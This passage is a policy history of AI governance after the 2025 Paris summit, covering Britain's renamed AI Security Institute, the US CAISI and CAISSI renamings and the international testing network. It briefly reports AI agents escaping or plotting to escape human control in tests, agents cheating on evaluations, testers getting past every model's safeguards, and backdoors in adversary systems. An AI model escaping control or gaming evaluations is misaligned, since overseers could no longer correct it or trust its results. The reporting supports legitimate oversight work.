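The Future of Life Institute went further than most critics and called on countries not to sign the declaration, which, according to CSIS, it considered extremely vague and unambitious. There is no sign that this call swayed any government. The institute's position on signing matched that of US Vice President JD Vance, although he had just dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

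Britain and the United States had different reasons for not signing. Tegmark told Davies that the text failed to address security threats and that "this weakness led countries not to sign". His explanation matches what Britain said about its own decision but not the reported American objections, and strong promises on frontier safety might have pleased the US government even less. A column carried by Deccan Herald called it strange that Britain had refused for what seemed to be the opposite reason to the American one.

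Zvi thought the summit statement was harmful, not just inadequate. In his view, Britain gave the right reason for refusing to sign it, while the United States refused for the wrong reason, after asking for the omissions that made the statement so bad.

That last accusation rests on a report in The Times, also relayed by RUSI, that Washington had told the organisers not to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The texts support it only in part. Both the leaked draft and the final statement mention the UN and AI's use of energy, so if the Americans made those two demands, the organisers did not meet them. Existential risk was missing from the draft of 30 January, ten days after Trump took office. American pressure could have contributed to that, but the French organisers were already willing to leave the subject out.

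Some critics made both kinds of objection. Wildeford, who was glad that neither country signed, disliked the "platitudes" about diversity and inclusion as well as the omission of misuse and loss of control. He also thought the attention to energy was misplaced, because a ChatGPT query used about as much energy as two minutes of YouTube. The French organisers were worried about the total demand of new data centres, and a per-query comparison is of little use in estimating that.

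Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British safety institute, told Transformer that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing, and that signing it would not be in the new American administration's interests. If the United States refused, he said, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". Making Britain's decision depend on the American one is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, since the draft was equally weak whether or not the United States signed it.

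### The case for the Paris agenda

Company leaders were much happier with the summit. Sundar Pichai of Google said there that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral, called for faster adoption, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Sam Altman thought the Paris summit had "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI executives said that, in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting large data centres built than in discussing safety. OpenAI stood to benefit from that account, but the public speeches support it.

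Some people with no product to sell also welcomed the new agenda. MacCarthy explained why with a history of the term "AI safety". In 2023 prominent people signed open letters warning that AI might cause human extinction. He wrote that politicians were embarrassed to endorse these fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted a vague term that could also cover cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation. The imagined danger of extinction, he argued, then distracted people from real dangers.

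His history is partly right, since the summit documents did use "safety" for very different dangers. But he overstated his case when he said that the institutes had focused only on what he called real risks, because the British institute's first testing plans covered loss of control. Those plans included tests for deception, which are useful whether or not one believes AI could cause human extinction.

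Like Bengio and Amodei, MacCarthy called Paris a missed opportunity, but for the opposite reason. He thought the United States and Britain should have signed the statement because that would have made the retreat from existential risk final. Tasioulas and colleagues, who also called Paris a missed opportunity, liked the statement's attention to human rights, inclusion and work but regretted that the leading democracies had not agreed on a common approach to regulation.

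The wider agenda mattered most to groups that had been on the margins at Bletchley. Christy Hoffman, who leads the global union federation UNI, warned in remarks reported by Axios that even modest projections had AI displacing many millions of workers within five years. *AI Action Summit in Paris*, which Müller and Spielkamp wrote for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, said that the debate on making AI sustainable had reached international politics and was "there to stay". Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Transformer that the planned energy observatory was an important step forward, but he also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

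In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed governments' mention of information integrity but criticized them for committing to no concrete measures. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the power of large technology companies, supported the aim of putting the public interest first. They feared that the "false urgency" of an arms race would overwhelm this aim as governments courted industry in private.

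These groups would have disagreed with Amodei about which dangers were urgent, but they often judged the results much as he did. Those most content with the outcome tended to value the meeting more than the summit statement. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, told Axios that "the right conversations are happening because the right people are here", even without tangible progress. The Partnership was among the organisations that endorsed the statement.

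### What safety advocates did next

In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that steering the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's agenda would be a mistake, because any attempt to combine extreme risks, economic growth and social justice would water down all three. He argued that safety and security needed separate meetings, with technical and security experts and a focus on the most advanced models. He thought the United States would accept this more easily than broad regulation.

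Ó hÉigeartaigh expected cooperation to start with Britain and America testing models together, then expand to allied countries. He suggested that countries on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, could act as intermediaries with China. All three powers would want to keep criminals and other non-state groups from using AI against critical infrastructure, and they might begin by sharing ways to protect models from attack. Velasco and colleagues had also proposed a separate track for advanced AI, but within the summit series. Ó hÉigeartaigh's proposal was more realistic after Vance's speech, though it did not cover the harms that worried Leslie.

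Other advocates tried to broaden their support instead. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a new campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines published *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding international limits that no AI developer or user may cross. The lack of such binding rules had been the second complaint about Paris. The signatories included economists, diplomats and human-rights figures as well as AI scientists, and the organisers listed disinformation beside engineered pandemics among the dangers.

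The Future of Life Institute changed its language and its audience. In October 2025 it launched an initiative on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at all intellectual tasks. Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and the Vatican's AI expert Paolo Benanti endorsed it, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Tegmark said that companies should not pursue superintelligence without a regulatory framework, and stressed that many people wanted powerful AI tools for science and medicine.

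The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. Its preamble describes a "race to replace" people as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs. It warns about national security, but also about childhood, family, faith and community, which hardly appeared in the institute's recommendations for Paris. These subjects suit American politics much better than "AI safety" does, and the warning about replacing people is close to Vance's own promise that AI would not replace human beings.

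A poll published with the declaration was meant to show wide support for the approach. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026 and reported that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI systems. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, and it is easy to prefer oversight when that doesn't require giving anything up. The poll is good evidence that the phrase "human oversight" is popular, but weaker evidence that voters would accept slower development to get that oversight.

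Some researchers also worked together despite the old divide between safety and ethics. Bengio and Russell signed an undated declaration by The Elders, a group of former heads of state and international officials, alongside Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social and environmental costs. In the Chinese version, the signatories say that the scope of AI safety must widen to include social, political and economic effects. This is nearly the opposite of Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice. A wider definition attracts more allies but also covers the subjects that the American government was refusing to sign up to.

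### How the predictions have fared

Transformer predicted from the draft's language on diversity, inclusion and sustainability that American officials were unlikely to sign, and within a week they had declined to.

Zvi wrote that the dream of international coordination through the summits was dead, though he added at the end of the same article that he did not think all future cooperation was dead. He expected governments to act only after a crisis, and probably not wisely. The meetings themselves continued, with India hosting the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and Switzerland due to host the next in Geneva in 2027.

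Wildeford predicted that opinion would change again, because the consensus on AI had been different in each year since 2022. Events in the first months after Paris did not support his prediction. As Lawfare noted, G7 leaders left deepfake fraud and AI-powered biological threats out of their 2025 statement on AI and prosperity, and concentrated on adoption and energy. But he had predicted the change for 2026. He also predicted that France would come to regret ignoring the International AI Safety Report, which is harder to check because governments rarely express such regret publicly.

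The G7 statement is a better test of Müller and Spielkamp's claim that sustainability would stay on the agenda. The leaders did address energy, but they were concerned about the strain on power grids and how to meet AI's demand for electricity. That is closer to Macron's "plug, baby, plug" than to Bouverot's warning that AI's trajectory was unsustainable.

Ó hÉigeartaigh expected a narrow security agenda to survive better in Washington. That has held up fairly well, since the American institute kept its national-security testing under a new name. He had hoped to build on the institutes' network as a shared forum, which also dropped "safety" from its name.

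Russell returned to Paris in February 2026 for his association's second conference, held with UNESCO. According to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026), he described AI agents escaping or plotting to escape human control and said test results were giving "flashing warning signals" that should move policymakers to act. His message had hardly changed in a year, but he could now cite more test results.

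Soon after the summit, Amodei told the podcast Hard Fork that people would look back in 2026 and 2027 at what officials and company leaders had said in Paris, and that "some people are going to look like fools", as quoted by Reece (2025). His written forecast for the technology was more cautious. He used "possibly" for 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly" only for 2030, so nobody can yet say he was wrong about the date.

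## Britain renames its AI Safety Institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle, the technology secretary, had represented Britain in Paris. The Munich conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy, suited the new name. Kyle was renaming an existing team. *AI Safety Institute*, an entry in the UK government's online directory of public bodies, lists the old institute as closed that day because of a change of name.

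### What Kyle announced

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a UK government press release issued the same day, said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

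Kyle argued in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that Britain could not have the economic benefits of AI without security, because businesses would only use systems they could trust. He said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", as Vance might have, but spent most of the speech on dangers. He reported that in 2024 AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. The institute's testers had also found ways around the safeguards of every model they tried.

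Some of the institute's work was new. A criminal misuse team's research with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, would include how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said reports of such images to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes them, had quadrupled in a year. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess what frontier models could do in dual-use science.

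Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers let people download them. He named no Chinese company in that passage, but he had opened the speech with DeepSeek as an example of sudden progress. Britain would share the results with its allies but not the public. Withholding them may be sensible when tests reveal how to misuse a model, but it makes the institute's work harder for outsiders to judge.

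Kyle said the tests were not "a barrier to market access". The institute could not block a model, so his statement did not reduce its powers, though it may have reassured American companies.

### The agreement with Anthropic

The same press release announced a partnership with Anthropic, which Kyle and Dario Amodei had signed the day before. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), they would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They also planned to use Anthropic's data on how people use its models at work, and to look at scientific research and the supply chain for advanced AI. The agreement was voluntary and was not legally binding. Anthropic later announced that the technology department had chosen it to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website,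 starting with support for job seekers.

The partnership created a possible conflict of interest. The technology department wanted Anthropic's help with public services while its institute was testing Anthropic's models for dangers, and the memorandum covered both relationships. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, responded to the renaming by saying that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". She was writing about military uses of AI and did not mention Anthropic, but her point also applies to this partnership.

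The danger was limited because Anthropic did not need the institute's approval to release anything, though a company can still benefit from a good report by government testers. By June 2026, according to its GOV.UK page, the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. This separated it somewhat from the department that had signed the agreement.

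### Was the decision older than the summit?

Critics immediately connected the new name with the Paris summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, in comments carried by UKAuthority, said that after refusing to sign the declaration, the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The government made the two decisions within a week of each other and gave the same reason for both. Kyle also connected them. Asked about the summit in an interview that Brooksl reported for the news company ITN, he said he was "very concerned" about national security risks from the most advanced AI, and that the main agreement had not dealt with them.

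Downing Street was still using the old name on 11 February. The institute also rewrote parts of its website, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that Politico had noticed some of the new wording matched themes in Vance's speech. All this is compatible with ministers having decided on the change in Paris or just afterwards.

But the announcement was too elaborate for officials to have prepared all of it in that time. Axios (2025) reported the coming change on 13 February, citing unnamed sources, and already had a statement from Kyle. The memorandum with Anthropic, also dated 13 February, uses the new name. Fortune published Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* (2025) at 7.01 pm in New York, one minute past midnight in London, which suggests that the government had briefed journalists and asked them not to publish until the 14th.

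If Kyle had decided on the change only when the Paris summit ended, officials would have had about two and a half days to set up a joint team with the Home Office, make plans with the defence laboratory and agree a text with Anthropic. They could have chosen a name in that time, but the rest almost certainly took longer. The new name may have been a late addition to an older plan.

Kyle's account also points to an earlier origin, though it is vague. He told ITN that after six or seven months of seeing the institute's work on chemical, biological and radiological dangers, he wanted to be "honest with the public" about what it did. He had become technology secretary in July 2024. He did not say in the interview, in Munich or in his later statements to Parliament when he had decided on the name.

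Governments had a political reason to drop the word "safety" well before Paris. Ritchie and colleagues quote Kara Frederick, a former head of technology policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation who later became an assistant to Trump. In 2024 she said the term "AI safety" was "radioactive in some very conservative circles". That year a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill to set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, whose name avoided the word. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Britain may have wanted to align its messaging with that of its American allies after Trump's victory, but they think the institute's basic objectives stayed the same.

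Ministers may have decided before the summit, with Washington in mind, to present AI policy as a matter of national security. That would explain both the institute's new name and Britain's reason for not signing the summit statement, since it would have been awkward to sign a text that never mentioned national security. This seems more likely than a sudden change of mind in Paris. The summit probably drew more attention to the announcement, and Vance's speech may have affected its wording, but Kyle would have had reason to rename the institute without either.

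### The work before and after

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", even though he was giving it a new team and ruling out one of its former subjects. He went further on 24 February, telling Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start.

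This was only partly true. Security had been a large part of the work since 2023, but Rishi Sunak had promised that the institute would study "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Meyer noted that it had invited researchers to apply for grants on such subjects. The first testing plans covered dual-use capabilities, effects on society, safeguards and loss of control. Kyle's announcement expanded the work on dual-use capabilities and kept the work on safeguards.

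The second part became narrower. Politico compared the institute's old and new websites and found that "societal resilience" had replaced "societal impacts" as a reason for testing models, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. The institute also removed references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to "individual welfare". Resilience here means society's ability to withstand damage from AI, which can include work on manipulation or fraud but has much less to do with whether a system treats people fairly.

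The fourth part, loss of control, is the best test of whether the work had changed, because it fits worst under the new name. The press release did not mention it. Meyer, writing hours before Kyle's speech in Munich, concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at the "potential for AI running amok". In the speech, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He said that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and that governments had to avoid it "at all costs". His wording was stronger than anything in the Paris statement and close to the language of Bletchley.

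Kyle (2025) repeated the point in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons technology committee. He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that Britain could not afford to ignore this.

The institute's later work supports what he said. Its May 2025 research agenda included alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, and control, which means preventing harm from systems that do not. That July, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with Anthropic among the backers. It also kept testing models for the skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers, which was one of the dangers in its 2023 plans.

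Neither the press release nor Kyle's speech announced a change in the institute's budget or gave a funding figure for the criminal misuse team. In April, a Conservative peer told the House of Lords that the institute "clearly needs resources".

The official description of the institute soon moved away from the language used in Munich. In July, Clark (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* that the government had set up the institute to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The institute still described its mission in almost the same words in June 2026. Neither description mentions crime or national security, and either would have suited the old AI Safety Institute. The research had changed much less than the name, apart from the narrower work on society and the new work on crime.

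### What critics and supporters said

Most British criticism was about bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. This was a good argument to put to Kyle, who had said that adoption depended on trust. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that the government would let the largest internet companies make decisions about training data.

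Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, but it did not reply before he published. Kyle answered ten days later in his letter to Onwurah. He said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that a system is fit for use. These programmes could help an employer or a hospital choose a fairer tool, but Kyle did not say that either would test frontier models for bias, which the institute had originally planned to do.

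A government spokesperson told SC UK in *More Than a Name* that the institute's mandate was now "crystal clear" and matched what the public expected of it. Suzanne Button of Elastic, a software company with a security business, welcomed the attention to immediate risks but said the results would depend on whether the institute's work led to practical safeguards.

Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the weaknesses of frontier models in defence, where an adversary could exploit a model's flaws or extract the sensitive data it was trained on. But she warned that superficial tests "under the banner of security" could make unready systems look acceptable to the armed forces. Renaming the institute does not remove this risk, because an institute that works closely with the defence ministry may come under pressure to help it adopt AI.

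Some people who cared most about catastrophic risk were fairly relaxed about the new name. Transformer described the renaming as primarily an attempt to "suck up to Trump", but also as a return to the most serious dangers. It argued that combining AI ethics and safety had made progress harder, because Republicans would reject a whole package over one part they disliked, and that work on extreme risks had a better chance of surviving under the name "security". Transformer acknowledged that bias would get little political attention in the near future.

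In Washington, the Center for AI Policy accepted the new name in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* but warned against reducing the subject to misuse, which it compared to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and "only worrying about who the pilot is". It thought American officials could copy the British name as long as they kept working on dangers within the systems themselves. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took much the same view. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said, as quoted in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

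British ministers soon used the renamed institute to defend their record on safety. On 29 April, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked in the House of Lords whether Britain was going backwards after refusing to sign in Paris. According to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, the technology minister Lord Vallance replied that it was "most certainly not", and pointed to the institute's tests and its links with similar bodies abroad. He said the government was still refining its proposals for the law Labour had promised on the most powerful models, and would begin a consultation later in the year.

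## The US institute and the international network drop the word "safety"

The American institute kept "safety" in its name for almost four months longer than the British one. But its position had begun to weaken before the Paris summit opened, and in late February 2025 it looked as though it might close.

### From Kelly's departure to the March agreement

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February, five days before the summit, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). She had worked on economic policy in Biden's White House. During her year as director, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. When NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the institute, announced the agreements in 2024, Kelly called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological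 innovation".

Two days after she left, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cited three unnamed people who said that none of the institute's technical staff would travel to Paris. The White House told Reuters that Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of its Office of Science and Technology Policy would go, so Vance had AI policy advisers with him but not the people who tested models. He had not yet given his speech, so it cannot have caused her departure or the makeup of the delegation.

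On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissals of probationary employees. Axios (2025) connected this with Vance's "hand-wringing" remark and the British name change, but also pointed out that Trump's cost-cutting team was dismissing probationary staff across the government. Most of the institute's employees were on probation because the office was so new, so the cuts would have threatened it whatever the White House thought of AI safety. In *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for", which turned out to be wrong.

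In early March, NIST sent a revised research agreement to members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of about 200 outside partners. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a Wired report, the new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. It asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped references to tools for tracing where content came from and labelling synthetic content. Authenticating AI-generated content had been one of the institute's original jobs in 2023.

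Biometric Update described the change as an instruction to scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Wired's account is narrower. It concerns the wording of a membership agreement, under which researchers could presumably still study dangerous capabilities. Even so, NIST had taken "AI safety" out of a document about the institute's work three months before "safety" was removed from the institute's name.

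### Lutnick's announcement and Vance's speech

On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the word "safety" appears only as part of the old name. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* says that Vance "echoed" Lutnick in Paris, but Vance spoke in February, before Lutnick's statement. The statement does resemble Vance's remarks, more closely on some subjects than on others.

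Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Vance had attacked politically slanted AI models and European rules on misinformation, but he had never called national security a pretext. Lutnick gave no example, and the institute itself had no power to censor or regulate anyone. He also left out "ideological bias", although Vance had made it one of his four points and NIST had just written it into the consortium agreement.

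Vance and Lutnick agreed most closely on foreign regulation. Vance had said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Lutnick told CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is an awkward job for a testing office, because finding that an American model was dangerous would give foreign regulators a reason to act.

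Both men worried about foreign adversaries without naming China. Vance had talked about authoritarian regimes stealing American AI and selling cheap equipment to America's allies. Lutnick was more concerned with what adversaries might hide in their own AI systems, such as backdoors (secret ways into a system or secret triggers for harmful behaviour). Vance had wanted American AI to remain "the gold standard", and Lutnick gave CAISI the more literal aim of "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

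Lutnick did not mention workers, Vance's fourth point. He did include testing American models for dangers to the public, which Vance had left out. CAISI would look for capabilities that might threaten national security, including help with biological and chemical weapons. In this respect Lutnick's announcement was more like Kyle's in Munich than like Vance's speech.

### CAISI's tasks

Lutnick gave the center six tasks:

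- to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified tests for national-security risks;
- to assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
- to look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
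- to develop and carry out tests with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies;
- to oppose burdensome foreign regulation and promote American standards abroad.

The guidelines, the testing agreements and the work with other agencies continued what the institute had done under Biden. It had set up its taskforce on national-security testing seven months earlier. The emphasis on adversaries' models and on opposing foreign rules was new.

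The purpose of the testing narrowed. NIST's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered "safety risks" in general and ways to reduce them, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The phrase "such as" allows for other risks, but loss of control is difficult to demonstrate before it happens, so an official could easily exclude it.

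Some people who had supported the old institute were relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation, which called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also expected the center to keep evaluating safety, while paying more attention to the potential of commercial AI. MeriTalk thought Lutnick had not abandoned safety concerns.

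Paulo Carvao, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, was less comfortable with the change. The day after the announcement, he said that the emphasis had moved "from safety to secure innovation" (Carvao, 2025). He found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick promised to hold AI systems to national-security standards but also said such standards would no longer limit innovators. By July Carvao saw a choice between two visions of AI governance, and thought the government was moving from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The list of tasks partly supports both sides, because CAISI kept most of the old institute's methods but Lutnick wanted it to use them for American industry as well as for the public.

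### What CAISI has evaluated

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended building an "evaluations ecosystem" and helping federal agencies run their own tests. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI tools before agencies used them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* noted that the announcement did not make clear whether the tests would cover the "ideological biases" that Trump had ordered agencies to avoid.

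CAISI also continued to test frontier models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do if someone gets past them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from the taskforce set up by Biden's government still take part. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, also reports a project on testing models without exposing confidential data, and an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

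The center also assessed Chinese models, as Lutnick had asked. One was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. Z.ai was the Chinese company that had made the Seoul commitments, under its earlier name, Zhipu.

That same month, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while officials put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials also had CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by criticizing "overly burdensome regulation", in language similar to Vance's. But its main supporters in the government, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, wanted testing to put more weight on security. Models such as Anthropic's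 Mythos, which could carry out cyberattacks, had disrupted the administration's hands-off policy.

OpenAI talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power. Without CAISI, security agencies might have taken over the testing and delayed releases for longer, so the company's position does not clearly match the behaviour Vance had warned about, in which a large company defends government oversight that might suit it. David Sacks, still advising the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment whoever ran it.

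CAISI kept testing during the dispute, but outsiders had less access to the results. Its website still had a notice of the GLM-5.2 assessment in November, so the ban on publishing may have ended or may never have covered Chinese models.

The center also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, an engineer who already led the Commerce Department office that oversees the center, became acting director.

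In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Transformer argued in July that the center had been "sidelined", though it was not under threat. It had played only a small part in that summer's decisions to restrict exports of Anthropic's models and to delay an OpenAI release. The British institute had almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their new models listed several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. These reports are an imperfect measure, because American testers may have passed some findings to the government in secret. Transformer also mentioned that Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's alignment work, was CAISI's "head of AI safety", so the center still used the term in a job title.

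Some members of Congress wanted to give the center a firmer legal basis. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 16 June, would require the Commerce Department to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. The proposed name replaces "standards" with "security" and does not bring back "safety".

### The 2026 renamings

In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium whose membership agreement it had rewritten the year before. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported the new name, the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the name reflected the group's "newly expanded goals", which included innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026). The consortium's six task groups would still work on measuring and evaluating AI.

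CAISI got another name that autumn. On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. It also covers an ordinary chatbot, because Trump defined it by the existing legal definition of AI in a passage quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* expected the immediate effects to be administrative.

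By 12 October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks that are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser.

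The center's work in the following weeks would have suited the old institute. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests for the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first to come out of the company's partnership with the center. On 24 November the center asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it, and is a common measure of whether AI makes weapons easier to build.

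The center has also looked beyond weapons and foreign adversaries. It has written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and NIST has published the center's advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of advanced systems. Both subjects concern problems that can arise before a model reaches any criminal or hostile state, and both are closer to the Bletchley governments' worries about control than Lutnick's three examples were.

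### The international network

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change followed a meeting in San Diego that CAISI hosted alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) traces the news to a statement by the British institute on 8 December. The British technology department, DSIT, published its own announcement the next day.

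DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the group's "re-focus" reflected "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". This explains very little, because in 2023 governments had also given the speed of AI development as a reason for working on safety. The new name was at least accurate, because the network had mostly compared ways of testing models since its first joint trial in November 2024. The name also let members avoid choosing between "safety", which the American government had dropped, and "security", which Britain had adopted.

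The network's members could agree on how to measure AI even if they had different reasons for doing so. In the British announcement, a minister said the network's mission was to "make trust the foundation of progress", and Adam Beaumont, the British institute's interim director, wanted "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI" (DSIT, 2025). NIST described the network in language much closer to Vance's, about reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence".

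The United States had chaired the network's first meeting, but Britain now became its coordinator. According to the AI Security Institute, all ten founding members remained. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reported that they discussed automated evaluations in San Diego and later met in Seoul to continue the work. In July 2026 they issued a guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which begins by explaining how to define a test's aims and choose a suitable test.

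Most members did not follow Britain and the United States in dropping "safety" from their institutes' names. When the network changed its name, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea still had bodies called AI safety institutes, and Australia had announced one weeks earlier. The full name of France's INESIA includes *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security.

| Old name | New name | Date | Stated reason |
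|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (Britain) | AI Security Institute | February 2025 | To reflect its focus on serious risks with security implications |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | To evaluate and support American innovation while keeping AI secure |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 | Long-term priorities and the pace of AI development |
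| AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium | May 2026 | "Newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption |
| CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | By 12 October 2026 | None specific to the center; Trump had ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" |
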